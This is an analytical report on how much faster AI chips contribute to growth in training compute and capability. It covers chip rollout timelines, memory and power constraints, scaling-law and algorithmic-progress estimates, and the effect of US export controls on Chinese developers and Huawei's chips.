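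Since 2020, frontier runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The model leaves out practical matters, such as whether a developer can add new chips or improve the training method during a run. Doing so would reduce the disadvantage of a long run.

If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold. The share of growth from faster chips would rise from 21% to 27%, even though chips would be improving no faster than before. Developers could make up the loss by building larger clusters or by spreading a run across several. Google already used more than one cluster for Gemini 2.5 Pro, as did OpenAI for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their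 limits*.

### From announcement to a trained model

A new chip affects training compute only after a manufacturer has made it in volume, an operator has installed it and a developer has finished a run on it. The table compares Nvidia's last three chip generations. Epoch AI estimated the unit counts from Nvidia's revenue.

| Chip | Announced | First sales | Sales in volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | March 2022 | about 6,000 in July–September 2022 | about 150,000 in April–June 2023 |
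| Blackwell | March 2024 | about 200,000 B200s in October–December 2024 | most of the compute Nvidia sold by the end of 2025 |
| Rubin | January 2026 | nearly $20 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026 | the same quarter |

H100 sales rose for two years after the first deliveries and peaked at nearly 800,000, including H200s, in the third quarter of 2024. That July, 28 months after Nvidia announced the H100, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Rahman reports in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* that Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100s. Other developers had already released H100-trained models, but few frontier models have such a clear public record.

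Blackwell reached customers in volume much sooner than Hopper did. Nvidia sold over 30 times as many B200s in their first quarter as H100s in theirs. By early 2026, the improved B300 alone made up most of the computing capacity Nvidia sold. The first frontier model trained mainly on Blackwell is hard to date because developers of closed models seldom say which chips they used for each part of training.

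Nvidia had published targets for Rubin by March 2025, well before the formal launch. Epoch AI found no Rubin sales in Nvidia's accounts up to July 2026. Sales in the following quarter were nearly $20 billion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), Nvidia says its largest cloud customers needed about a month to get Rubin systems running, half as long as for Blackwell. No frontier model trained mainly on Rubin is known yet. A six-month training run that started in November 2026 would end in May 2027, and the developer would still have to test the model. Reinforcement learning on an existing model could use the new chips sooner.

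Installation is usually a small part of the delay. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install chips in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. But because sales are growing so quickly, even a short delay leaves many chips out of use. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running if operators took one quarter to install them, and about 12 million if they took two.

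Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 2.1 years to build, so a developer who wants to fill one with Rubin's successor has to start building before Nvidia has settled the chip's specifications.

### What limits supply

Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors in November 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. The shortage was mostly of parts other than the processor. Epoch AI found that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins processor dies and memory stacks into one unit) limited chip production in 2025, while factories could make enough dies.

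Memory has also become the largest component cost. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts it at 63% of chip designers' component spending, up from 52% in early 2024. Nvidia has responded by reserving supplies years ahead. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and the company attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts. More than half of the total, $203 billion, is for the financial year ending in January 2028.

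Faster arithmetic matters more when memory is scarce. Rubin has no more memory than the GB300. If Nvidia could buy only enough memory for a million chips, making Rubins instead of GB300s would raise total 16-bit speed 1.6-fold. Faster chips would account for all of the growth in new capacity, because the number of chips couldn't grow. The actual shortage has never been that severe, but it does increase the share of growth that comes from faster chips.

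Power limits where and when companies can use the chips. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes, and it expects to have more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. Each gigawatt costs about $38 billion up front, so the limit is also financial.

So far, companies have found the money. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will spend $770 billion on capital investment in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. However, this spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow more or draw on reserves. Nvidia now helps finance its own customers. It has guaranteed up to $105 billion for one campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease.

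Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's building plans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Such growth depends on investors' expectations of future revenue, and those expectations could change faster than a company can build a memory factory.

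### How laboratories divide their compute

A developer can increase training compute without any new chips being made, by taking a larger share of the chips that exist. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the estimates for the end of 2025 are as follows:

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
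| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably running. Cloud customers, smaller developers, and systems that recommend videos and advertisements used much of the rest.

OpenAI's growth provides another check on how much better chips contribute. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, its data centre power rose about 9.5-fold and its computing capacity about 17-fold. Capacity per watt therefore rose about 1.8-fold, which accounts for about a fifth of the growth in capacity on a logarithmic scale. The check is not fully independent, because Epoch AI calculated the capacity from the power figures and chip specifications. OpenAI's figure for 2023 is also heavily rounded.

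OpenAI's capacity quadrupled each year while the world's roughly tripled. OpenAI can't keep outgrowing the world for long. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's capacity and kept growing at OpenAI's rate, they would have about 80% within five years. From then on they could grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining 4-fold annual growth would then require investment to more than double every year, even as chips improve.

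Laboratories can also shift compute between uses. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D). The final training run, which produces the model that a company releases, is only a small part of R&D. The rest includes experiments, synthetic data and models that never reach the public. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the final runs' share at three companies:

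| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they listed their shares. Denain and Wu converted the training compute of each company's released models into hours of chip time, using an assumed utilisation, and multiplied the hours by a rental price of roughly $1.50 to $3. They compared the result with R&D spending one quarter earlier, since companies pay for training before they release a model.

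MiniMax's figure is the least certain. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of the company's training cost, and Denain and Wu could only narrow that model's cost to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%. The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP, and because experiments often leave chips idle, final runs probably make up a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

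If OpenAI's 2024 share still held in 2025, final runs took only about 5% of its total compute. OpenAI could then have doubled the size of its final runs by moving another 5% of the total from experiments or serving users. For the same reason, faster chips may at first lead to more experiments without increasing the size of the largest run.

### Old chips cost more while tokens cost less

In 2026 the price of using AI fell while the price of renting the chips rose. According to Observer, an American news site, Kress said on Nvidia's November earnings call that token prices had dropped by nearly 60% since May. Kress also said that customers renewing multiyear rentals of the older Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, and that rents for the B300 had risen by more than 60% since its introduction. Nvidia has an interest in showing that its chips hold their value, and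 "up to twice" describes the most expensive renewals. But Epoch AI also reported in May that rental prices had risen by about 30% that year.

The two prices can move in opposite directions because a third quantity connects them:

cost per token = rent per chip-hour ÷ tokens per chip-hour

If rent rises by 60% and the cost per token falls by 60%, each chip must produce four times as many tokens per hour (1.6 ÷ 0.4). This is only a rough guide because the real figures cover different periods. Software updates alone tripled the B300's output in SemiAnalysis's tests, and together with smaller or more efficient models they can produce a fourfold gain. Some operators may also have accepted lower profits, and customers may have moved to cheaper models.

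Rents rose because demand grew faster than supply. Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce grows 3- to 4-fold a year, while demand grows about 10-fold. At that rate, demand rises 3.2-fold in six months, so customers would spend about a quarter more in total even after a 60% price cut. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a case of the Jevons paradox, in which a lower price increases use so much that total spending rises.

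Operators can't get enough new chips, so they keep renting old ones. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an older SpaceXAI site with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Training has to compete for the same chips. A lab that renews a Hopper contract at twice the old rate gets half as much training compute per dollar, unless it uses the chips more efficiently.

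## What statistical studies say compute adds to capability

Faster chips supply about a fifth of the growth in training compute. To work out how much this adds to capability, researchers need to know how much a model improves with extra compute and how fast models improve for other reasons. Most of their estimates come from comparing released models.

### The scaling law for loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula for a model's loss, or prediction error, to the results:

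loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training.

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same amount of compute as Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

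If the developer always picks the best split, both penalties shrink together, and the part of the loss above E falls as a power of compute:

loss − E ∝ compute^(−γ), where γ = αβ ÷ (α + β)

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives γ as 0.154 for Hoffmann's experiments and 0.093 for its own, which used different text and a different tokenizer. Doubling compute multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−γ), which is 0.90 for Hoffmann's experiments and 0.94 for the paper's own.

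| Increase in compute | Fall in reducible loss, γ = 0.154 | Fall in reducible loss, γ = 0.093 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.36× (a year of faster chips) | 5% | 3% |
| 2× | 10% | 6% |
| 5× (a year's growth in training compute) | 22% | 14% |

Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute at the higher value of γ and about 1,700 times at the lower one. Total loss falls by a smaller proportion than reducible loss. If E is 1.9 and a model's loss is 2.4, doubling the compute lowers the loss to about 2.35 at the higher γ or 2.37 at the lower one.

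Developers often deliberately depart from the usual rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this rule gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A smaller model trained on more text needs more training compute to reach the same loss, but it costs less to run.

### Why lower loss does not translate directly into task success

Loss is an average over all tokens, including many that are easy to predict and a few that determine whether a program works. Small improvements also compound over a long task. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a task of 50 independent steps about 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 8% of the time.

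Benchmarks distort the picture further, because a score can't go below 0% or above 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, whose method underlies the ECI, describe the relation with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A sudden jump on one benchmark can come from steady progress in capability. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 4, and a new model is 0.3 units more capable than the old one. If the old model was far too weak for the test, the score might rise from 2% to 6%. In the middle of the curve, the same improvement raises the score from 35% to 65%, and near the top it raises it from 98% to 99%.

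A lower loss doesn't always come with a higher benchmark score. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes experiments from September 2026 in which the training recipe of GPT-NeoX (2022) gave a lower loss on a standard text collection than GPT-2's (2019), but a lower benchmark score at the largest scale tested. The experimenters suspect noise in the benchmark. Researchers have also found tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern they call inverse scaling.

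### Estimates from released models

To measure algorithmic progress, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, added time to Hoffmann's formula. They assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more every year:

effective parameters = N × e^(a × years)

effective tokens = D × e^(b × years)

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" fitted the growth rates a and b to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using results on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.4. In a separate calculation, greater compute accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement and algorithms for the rest.

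This method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any date. But a developer with more compute may also have better methods, and the formula then attributes the effect of one to the other. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by a co-author of the 2024 study, concedes that this is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Parker Whitfill, who raised the problem, showed that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate. Using updated data, the essay also gives a much wider interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year.

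The Rosetta Stone study tackles the problem by comparing models that share a recipe. Ho, Denain and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability number per model. They then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Better methods raise b. Estimating k required models that differ in compute but not in method, and each of Meta's LLaMA families provided four. k averaged 0.168, so doubling the compute adds 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12 units. Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have added about 0.30. That is equivalent to the compute needed for a given capability falling sixfold each year.

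| Family | k | Yearly gain from better methods | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

The researchers distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. The estimate of k is based entirely on twelve models from one company.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) has the highest estimate. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The paper fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability level with the least compute. By this method, the compute requirement fell 16- to 60-fold a year. A comment on the paper's forum version gives slopes of 17-, 26- and 17-fold a year at three capability levels. According to Epoch AI's essay, the analyst's overall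 best guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Such lines often rest on a handful of models, which can make the results absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models would imply that compute requirements fall fivefold every month, or 244-million-fold in a year.

A developer trying to match an existing model can train a smaller one on its output, a method called distillation, but the first developer to reach a new level of capability has no better model to copy. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute.

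### Estimates from experiments and prices

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained old and new designs themselves to measure how much each innovation cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss. They removed components one at a time from a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and found that removing most of them changed the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All the tested changes since the LSTM, the leading design before the transformer, together cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate gains.

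At this small scale, even adding published estimates for better data and other untested changes gives less than 100-fold progress. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implied about 22,000-fold. Scale accounts for much of the difference, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolated to a typical large run of 2023, the gains are:

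352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Hoffmann's split) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

That comes to about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The two changes whose value grows with compute account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. If this is right, much of the progress that looked like a steady stream of inventions came from developers building larger models, which got more out of two old inventions. Growth in compute, including the part from faster chips, would then have caused some of the measured algorithmic progress.

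The extrapolation is very long, however. The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters and runs of up to about 10¹⁸ FLOP, or under 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, while the result covers runs of about 10²² FLOP. A small error in how fast the gap between the designs grows would shift the total considerably, although the two changes still made up most of the gain with that rate set 25% higher or lower.

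Better training text could account for much of the progress too. The Dwarkesh Podcast experiments combined model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Newer text cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of only about 15 over six years, or 1.57 a year. The tests were easy multiple-choice questions, and the runs were too small to show gains that appear only at scale. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for the period up to 2024 but argues that algorithms have started to matter more since then, with reinforcement learning and new model designs.

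Another measure is the price companies charge to run open models, which Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT studied. Anyone can offer these models, so competition should keep the lowest price close to cost. Using current prices for old and new models also removes most of the effect of better chips, since providers now run them all on similar hardware. At a fixed quality, inference became 3 to 10 times cheaper per year. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a paper from the same group, puts the gain at about 3-fold after dividing out falling hardware prices, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. That essay attributes most of the gain to distillation and says the figure should not be taken as confirmation of the 3-fold estimate for training, since the two measure different things.

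| Study | What it measures | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.4× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark capability | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, experiments | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | – |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small-scale pretraining, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |
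| Gundlach and colleagues, prices | Inference cost | 3–10× | – |

The narrow interval for the Dwarkesh Podcast experiments covers only one standard deviation of measurement error. It doesn't account for the choice of recipes and text, which the experimenters consider important.

### Why estimates run from 3 to 60

Part of the spread comes from assumptions about how much compute helps. If frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year and training compute grows fivefold, the Rosetta Stone formula gives:

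yearly gain from better methods = e^(0.55 ÷ k) ÷ 5

| k | Capability added by doubling compute | Implied gain from better methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.24 | 1× |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 3× |
| 0.168 | 0.12 | 5× |
| 0.12 | 0.08 | 20× |
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 49× |

Every row fits the same record of compute and capability. If extra compute added little to capability, better methods must have added a lot. Small changes in k have an enormous effect because k is in the exponent.

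The studies also count different things. The 2024 estimate of about 3 covers only pretraining, while MIRI's includes post-training, the later stage in which developers use reinforcement learning and similar methods. Epoch AI's essay cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved on some tests by as much as they would have with about 10 times the training compute. MIRI's data include these models, but the 2024 study's data end before they appeared.

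Uncounted compute raises the higher estimates. When a developer distils a small model from a large one, analysts usually count only the small model's training compute. Developers may also tune newer models to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. A trend line fitted only to the most efficient models also tends to be steeper than one fitted to typical models.

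Epoch AI's essay estimates the gain at about 10-fold a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Its author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says the guess might change from day to day. Threefold a year is a reasonable figure for pretraining, but probably too low for recent progress as a whole.

### Progress without faster chips

If training compute grows 5-fold a year and better algorithms add a factor of 3, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Without the 1.36-fold yearly improvement in chips, and with all else unchanged, training compute would grow 3.7-fold (5 ÷ 1.36) and effective compute would grow 11-fold.

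Going from 15 to 11 looks like a loss of more than a quarter. But capability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so logarithms give the better comparison:

ln 11 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.89

Progress would be about 11% slower, so a year's worth would take 13.5 months. For a developer limited by budget, price-performance matters more than speed per chip. Without the 1.49-fold yearly gain in price-performance, effective compute would grow 10-fold a year, and progress would be 15% slower.

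These results assume that algorithms would improve at the same rate with less compute. They might not, because researchers test new ideas by training models, and many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. Some innovations also pay off only at scale, as the transformer did. If a share d of algorithmic progress rises and falls with the growth rate of compute, then:

ln(growth in effective compute) = ln g + ln 3 × (1 − d + d × ln g ÷ ln 5)

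Here g is the yearly growth in compute without better chips.

| Yearly chip gain removed | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.36 (speed per chip) | 11.0×, 11% slower | 9.9×, 15% slower | 8.9×, 19% slower |
| 1.49 (price-performance) | 10.1×, 15% slower | 8.8×, 20% slower | 7.7×, 25% slower |

In the worst case in the table, a year's progress would take 16 months. Nobody has measured d for current research. If d were 88%, as in Gundlach's experiments, progress would be 18% slower without gains in chip speed, but the 88% comes from two changes that developers had already made by 2022.

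Chips contribute a smaller share of progress when algorithms improve faster. With d at 0, losing the 1.36-fold gain slows progress by 8% if algorithms improve 10-fold a year, and by 5% if they improve 60-fold. The estimate from the LLaMA models is similar. With k at 0.168, a 1.36-fold increase in compute adds 0.05 of the 0.55 units that the frontier gains each year, or 9%.

The calculation leaves out how companies would respond to slower chips, and it covers only training compute. Since reasoning models became common, developers have also been able to raise performance by letting a model generate more tokens per answer, and faster chips make those tokens cheaper.

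### The acceleration of 2024

If chips set the pace, capability should improve faster when chips do. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizons also began to grow 40% faster that October. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

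The peak speed of new chips showed no such change. Performance per dollar did start to improve faster that year, but this came from Blackwell chips, which reached customers too late to explain an acceleration that began in April.

Training compute as a whole is also unlikely to explain the acceleration. In the Rosetta Stone data, the frontier's yearly gain rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units. With k at 0.168, training compute would have to grow about 37-fold a year, instead of 5-fold, to account for the extra 0.337 units by itself. Nothing in the public record suggests growth near that rate.

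The acceleration is not certain. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, the method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. METR's result supports their finding, but both measures depend on many of the same models.

Hardware may still have helped, because the surge in chip sales in 2023 gave developers far more capacity for experiments and reinforcement learning. If it did, the number of chips probably contributed more than their speed, since the H100 had been on sale since 2022.

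### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how it fed doubts about whether larger pretraining runs were still worthwhile. GPT-4.5 scored 137 on the ECI, about 9 points above the first GPT-4o, and GPT-5 scored 150.

GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months all its gains came from post-training and more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used a fifth of Grok 4's compute, which would be about 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-5 or GPT-4.5, so these claims are outsiders' inferences.

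On the Rosetta Stone scale, GPT-5 is 0.56 units ahead of GPT-4.5. With k at 0.168, a developer using GPT-4.5's methods would have needed about 28 times as much compute to get the same improvement. The values of k from the three LLaMA families give a range of 16 to about 110 times. OpenAI made the improvement in six months, probably with less total training compute than it used for GPT-4.5, so a model's training compute can be a poor guide to its capability when methods are changing quickly.

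The comparison favours GPT-5 because its score is for a setting in which it reasons at length before answering, which GPT-4.5 doesn't do. Some of the compute has therefore moved from training to inference, where the ECI doesn't count it. Chips with faster memory make long reasoning cheaper and speed up the reinforcement learning that teaches it. GPT-5 is therefore strong evidence against judging models by training compute alone, but weaker evidence that chips are unimportant.

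### What correlation cannot settle

Compute and algorithms have improved together for more than a decade, often at the same companies. Better models attract investment, which pays for more chips, and more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. A statistical model can divide the gains in capability between compute and algorithms only by assuming how the two interact. The data include no version of GPT-4 trained with 2023 methods and ten times the compute, so nobody can check the split directly.

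None of these studies uses chip speed as a variable. They measure compute in total training FLOP, which counts an operation the same whether it ran on a new chip or an old one. They therefore can't measure any benefit from getting results sooner, such as a researcher being able to try three ideas in a week instead of two. They also can't show what a developer would have done without faster chips.

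Large controlled experiments would answer some of this. A company could train models with old and new methods at several scales, up to frontier scale, or give similar research teams different amounts of compute and compare their progress. Frontier developers probably have some of this information, since they test new methods at increasing scale before a major run, but they have commercial reasons to keep it secret.

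## What happened where fast chips were scarce

China is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on how fast chips affect AI development, because US export controls have restricted sales of AI chips there since October 2022. Comparing Chinese companies with their American rivals is still an imperfect test, because the Chinese companies found ways around the rules and also have less money. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

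### What the rules restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It stopped Nvidia from selling China any chip that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and link speed. Nvidia therefore made the H800, which has the H100's arithmetic circuits but exchanges data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900.

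In October 2023, BIS extended the limits to the H800. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, it also began to require licences for sales to restricted countries' companies anywhere in the world. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was much slower at arithmetic. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the US think tank Institute for Progress, rates the H200 as almost six times as powerful as the H20.

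In December 2024, BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory, a chip component (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*). It loosened its policy on finished chips in January 2026, when it began reviewing H200 sales to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). By November, however, Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200s, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

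Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips in other countries. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips in Southeast Asia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets these rentals. Exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-based companies.

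One unit is a trillion bit-operations per second, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. Those chips would take about five months to complete the 2.8 million GPU-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3. The threshold is low enough to cover a serious training run, though it is only about 0.05% of Colossus 2's capacity.

### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

Huawei makes China's main alternative to Nvidia's chips, the Ascend series. The table shows each chip's arithmetic speed as a multiple of the H100's, at 16 bits for the 910B and 910C and at 8 bits for the other chips.

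| Chip | Released | Arithmetic speed | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 2022 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1.0 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 8.8 | 19.2 (cut from 22) |

By this measure, Huawei's newest chip does less arithmetic than its predecessor, probably because of manufacturing. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on China's SMIC. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that fewer than half of SMIC's dies work, compared with 90% of TSMC's. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, so Huawei shrank each die from about 665 square millimetres to about 400.

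Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Huawei's chips would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing capacity. On a logarithmic scale, nearly three-fifths of this gap comes from Huawei's chips being slower, and the rest comes from Huawei making fewer of them.

Memory limits how many chips Huawei can make. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and the rest use foreign memory that was stockpiled or smuggled. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before the December 2024 rule, but Epoch AI expects that supply to run out this year. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

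Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two generations. The second, the Ascend 970, is due in late 2028 and should come close to the performance of Nvidia's B200, which arrived four years earlier. Huawei intends to stack arithmetic circuits in layers from 2030, because it can't shrink its transistors as fast as TSMC can. Nvidia will reportedly do the same in 2028, with smaller transistors. Epoch AI calculates that even if China's memory production grew 18-fold by 2030, Huawei would produce only 12% to 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

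Connecting more chips can make up for some of the difference. Huawei is about to ship a system of 8,192 chips, compared with the 72 in Nvidia's racks. But data sent between distant chips has to cross shared links, so the system's real speed depends heavily on how well the software keeps traffic between nearby chips. The software has been a weakness. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers helping, and went back to Nvidia.

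DeepSeek is now training V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to unnamed sources cited in *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. If V5 comes close to the frontier, it will be the best evidence so far that Huawei's hardware can support large-scale training.

### How much compute Chinese developers have

Huawei's output is a poor guide to how much compute Chinese developers can use, because they get much of it from other sources. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts their share of the world's compute at about an eighth, counting domestic, legally imported, smuggled and rented chips. Chips rented abroad make up roughly 30% of what Chinese firms have, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*.

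*Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives a similar share. In early 2025, China had 15% of the AI supercomputer performance in the paper's data, and the United States had 75%. Those figures show where the machines are rather than who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* estimates that the data cover only 10% to 20% of the world total.

Chinese developers also lack very large sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has 81,000 H100-equivalents. An Epoch AI analysis cited by Hindustan Times put this at around 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, but Colossus 2 now has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which makes Horinger's share about 5%. Epoch AI estimates that the world's largest site had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, so Horinger is a little over two years behind. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach only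 141,000 by early 2028.

### How far Chinese models lag

The gap in capability is much shorter. In January 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones on the ECI by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that top Chinese models were behind by "several months or more" across benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, programming and long agentic tasks.

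Cyber skills may lag further. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared DeepSeek's models with American ones and found the widest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. The best American model solved over 20% more of these tasks than DeepSeek's best. The newest DeepSeek model tested was V3.1, which newer models have long since overtaken, and the comparison measured the gap in scores rather than in months.

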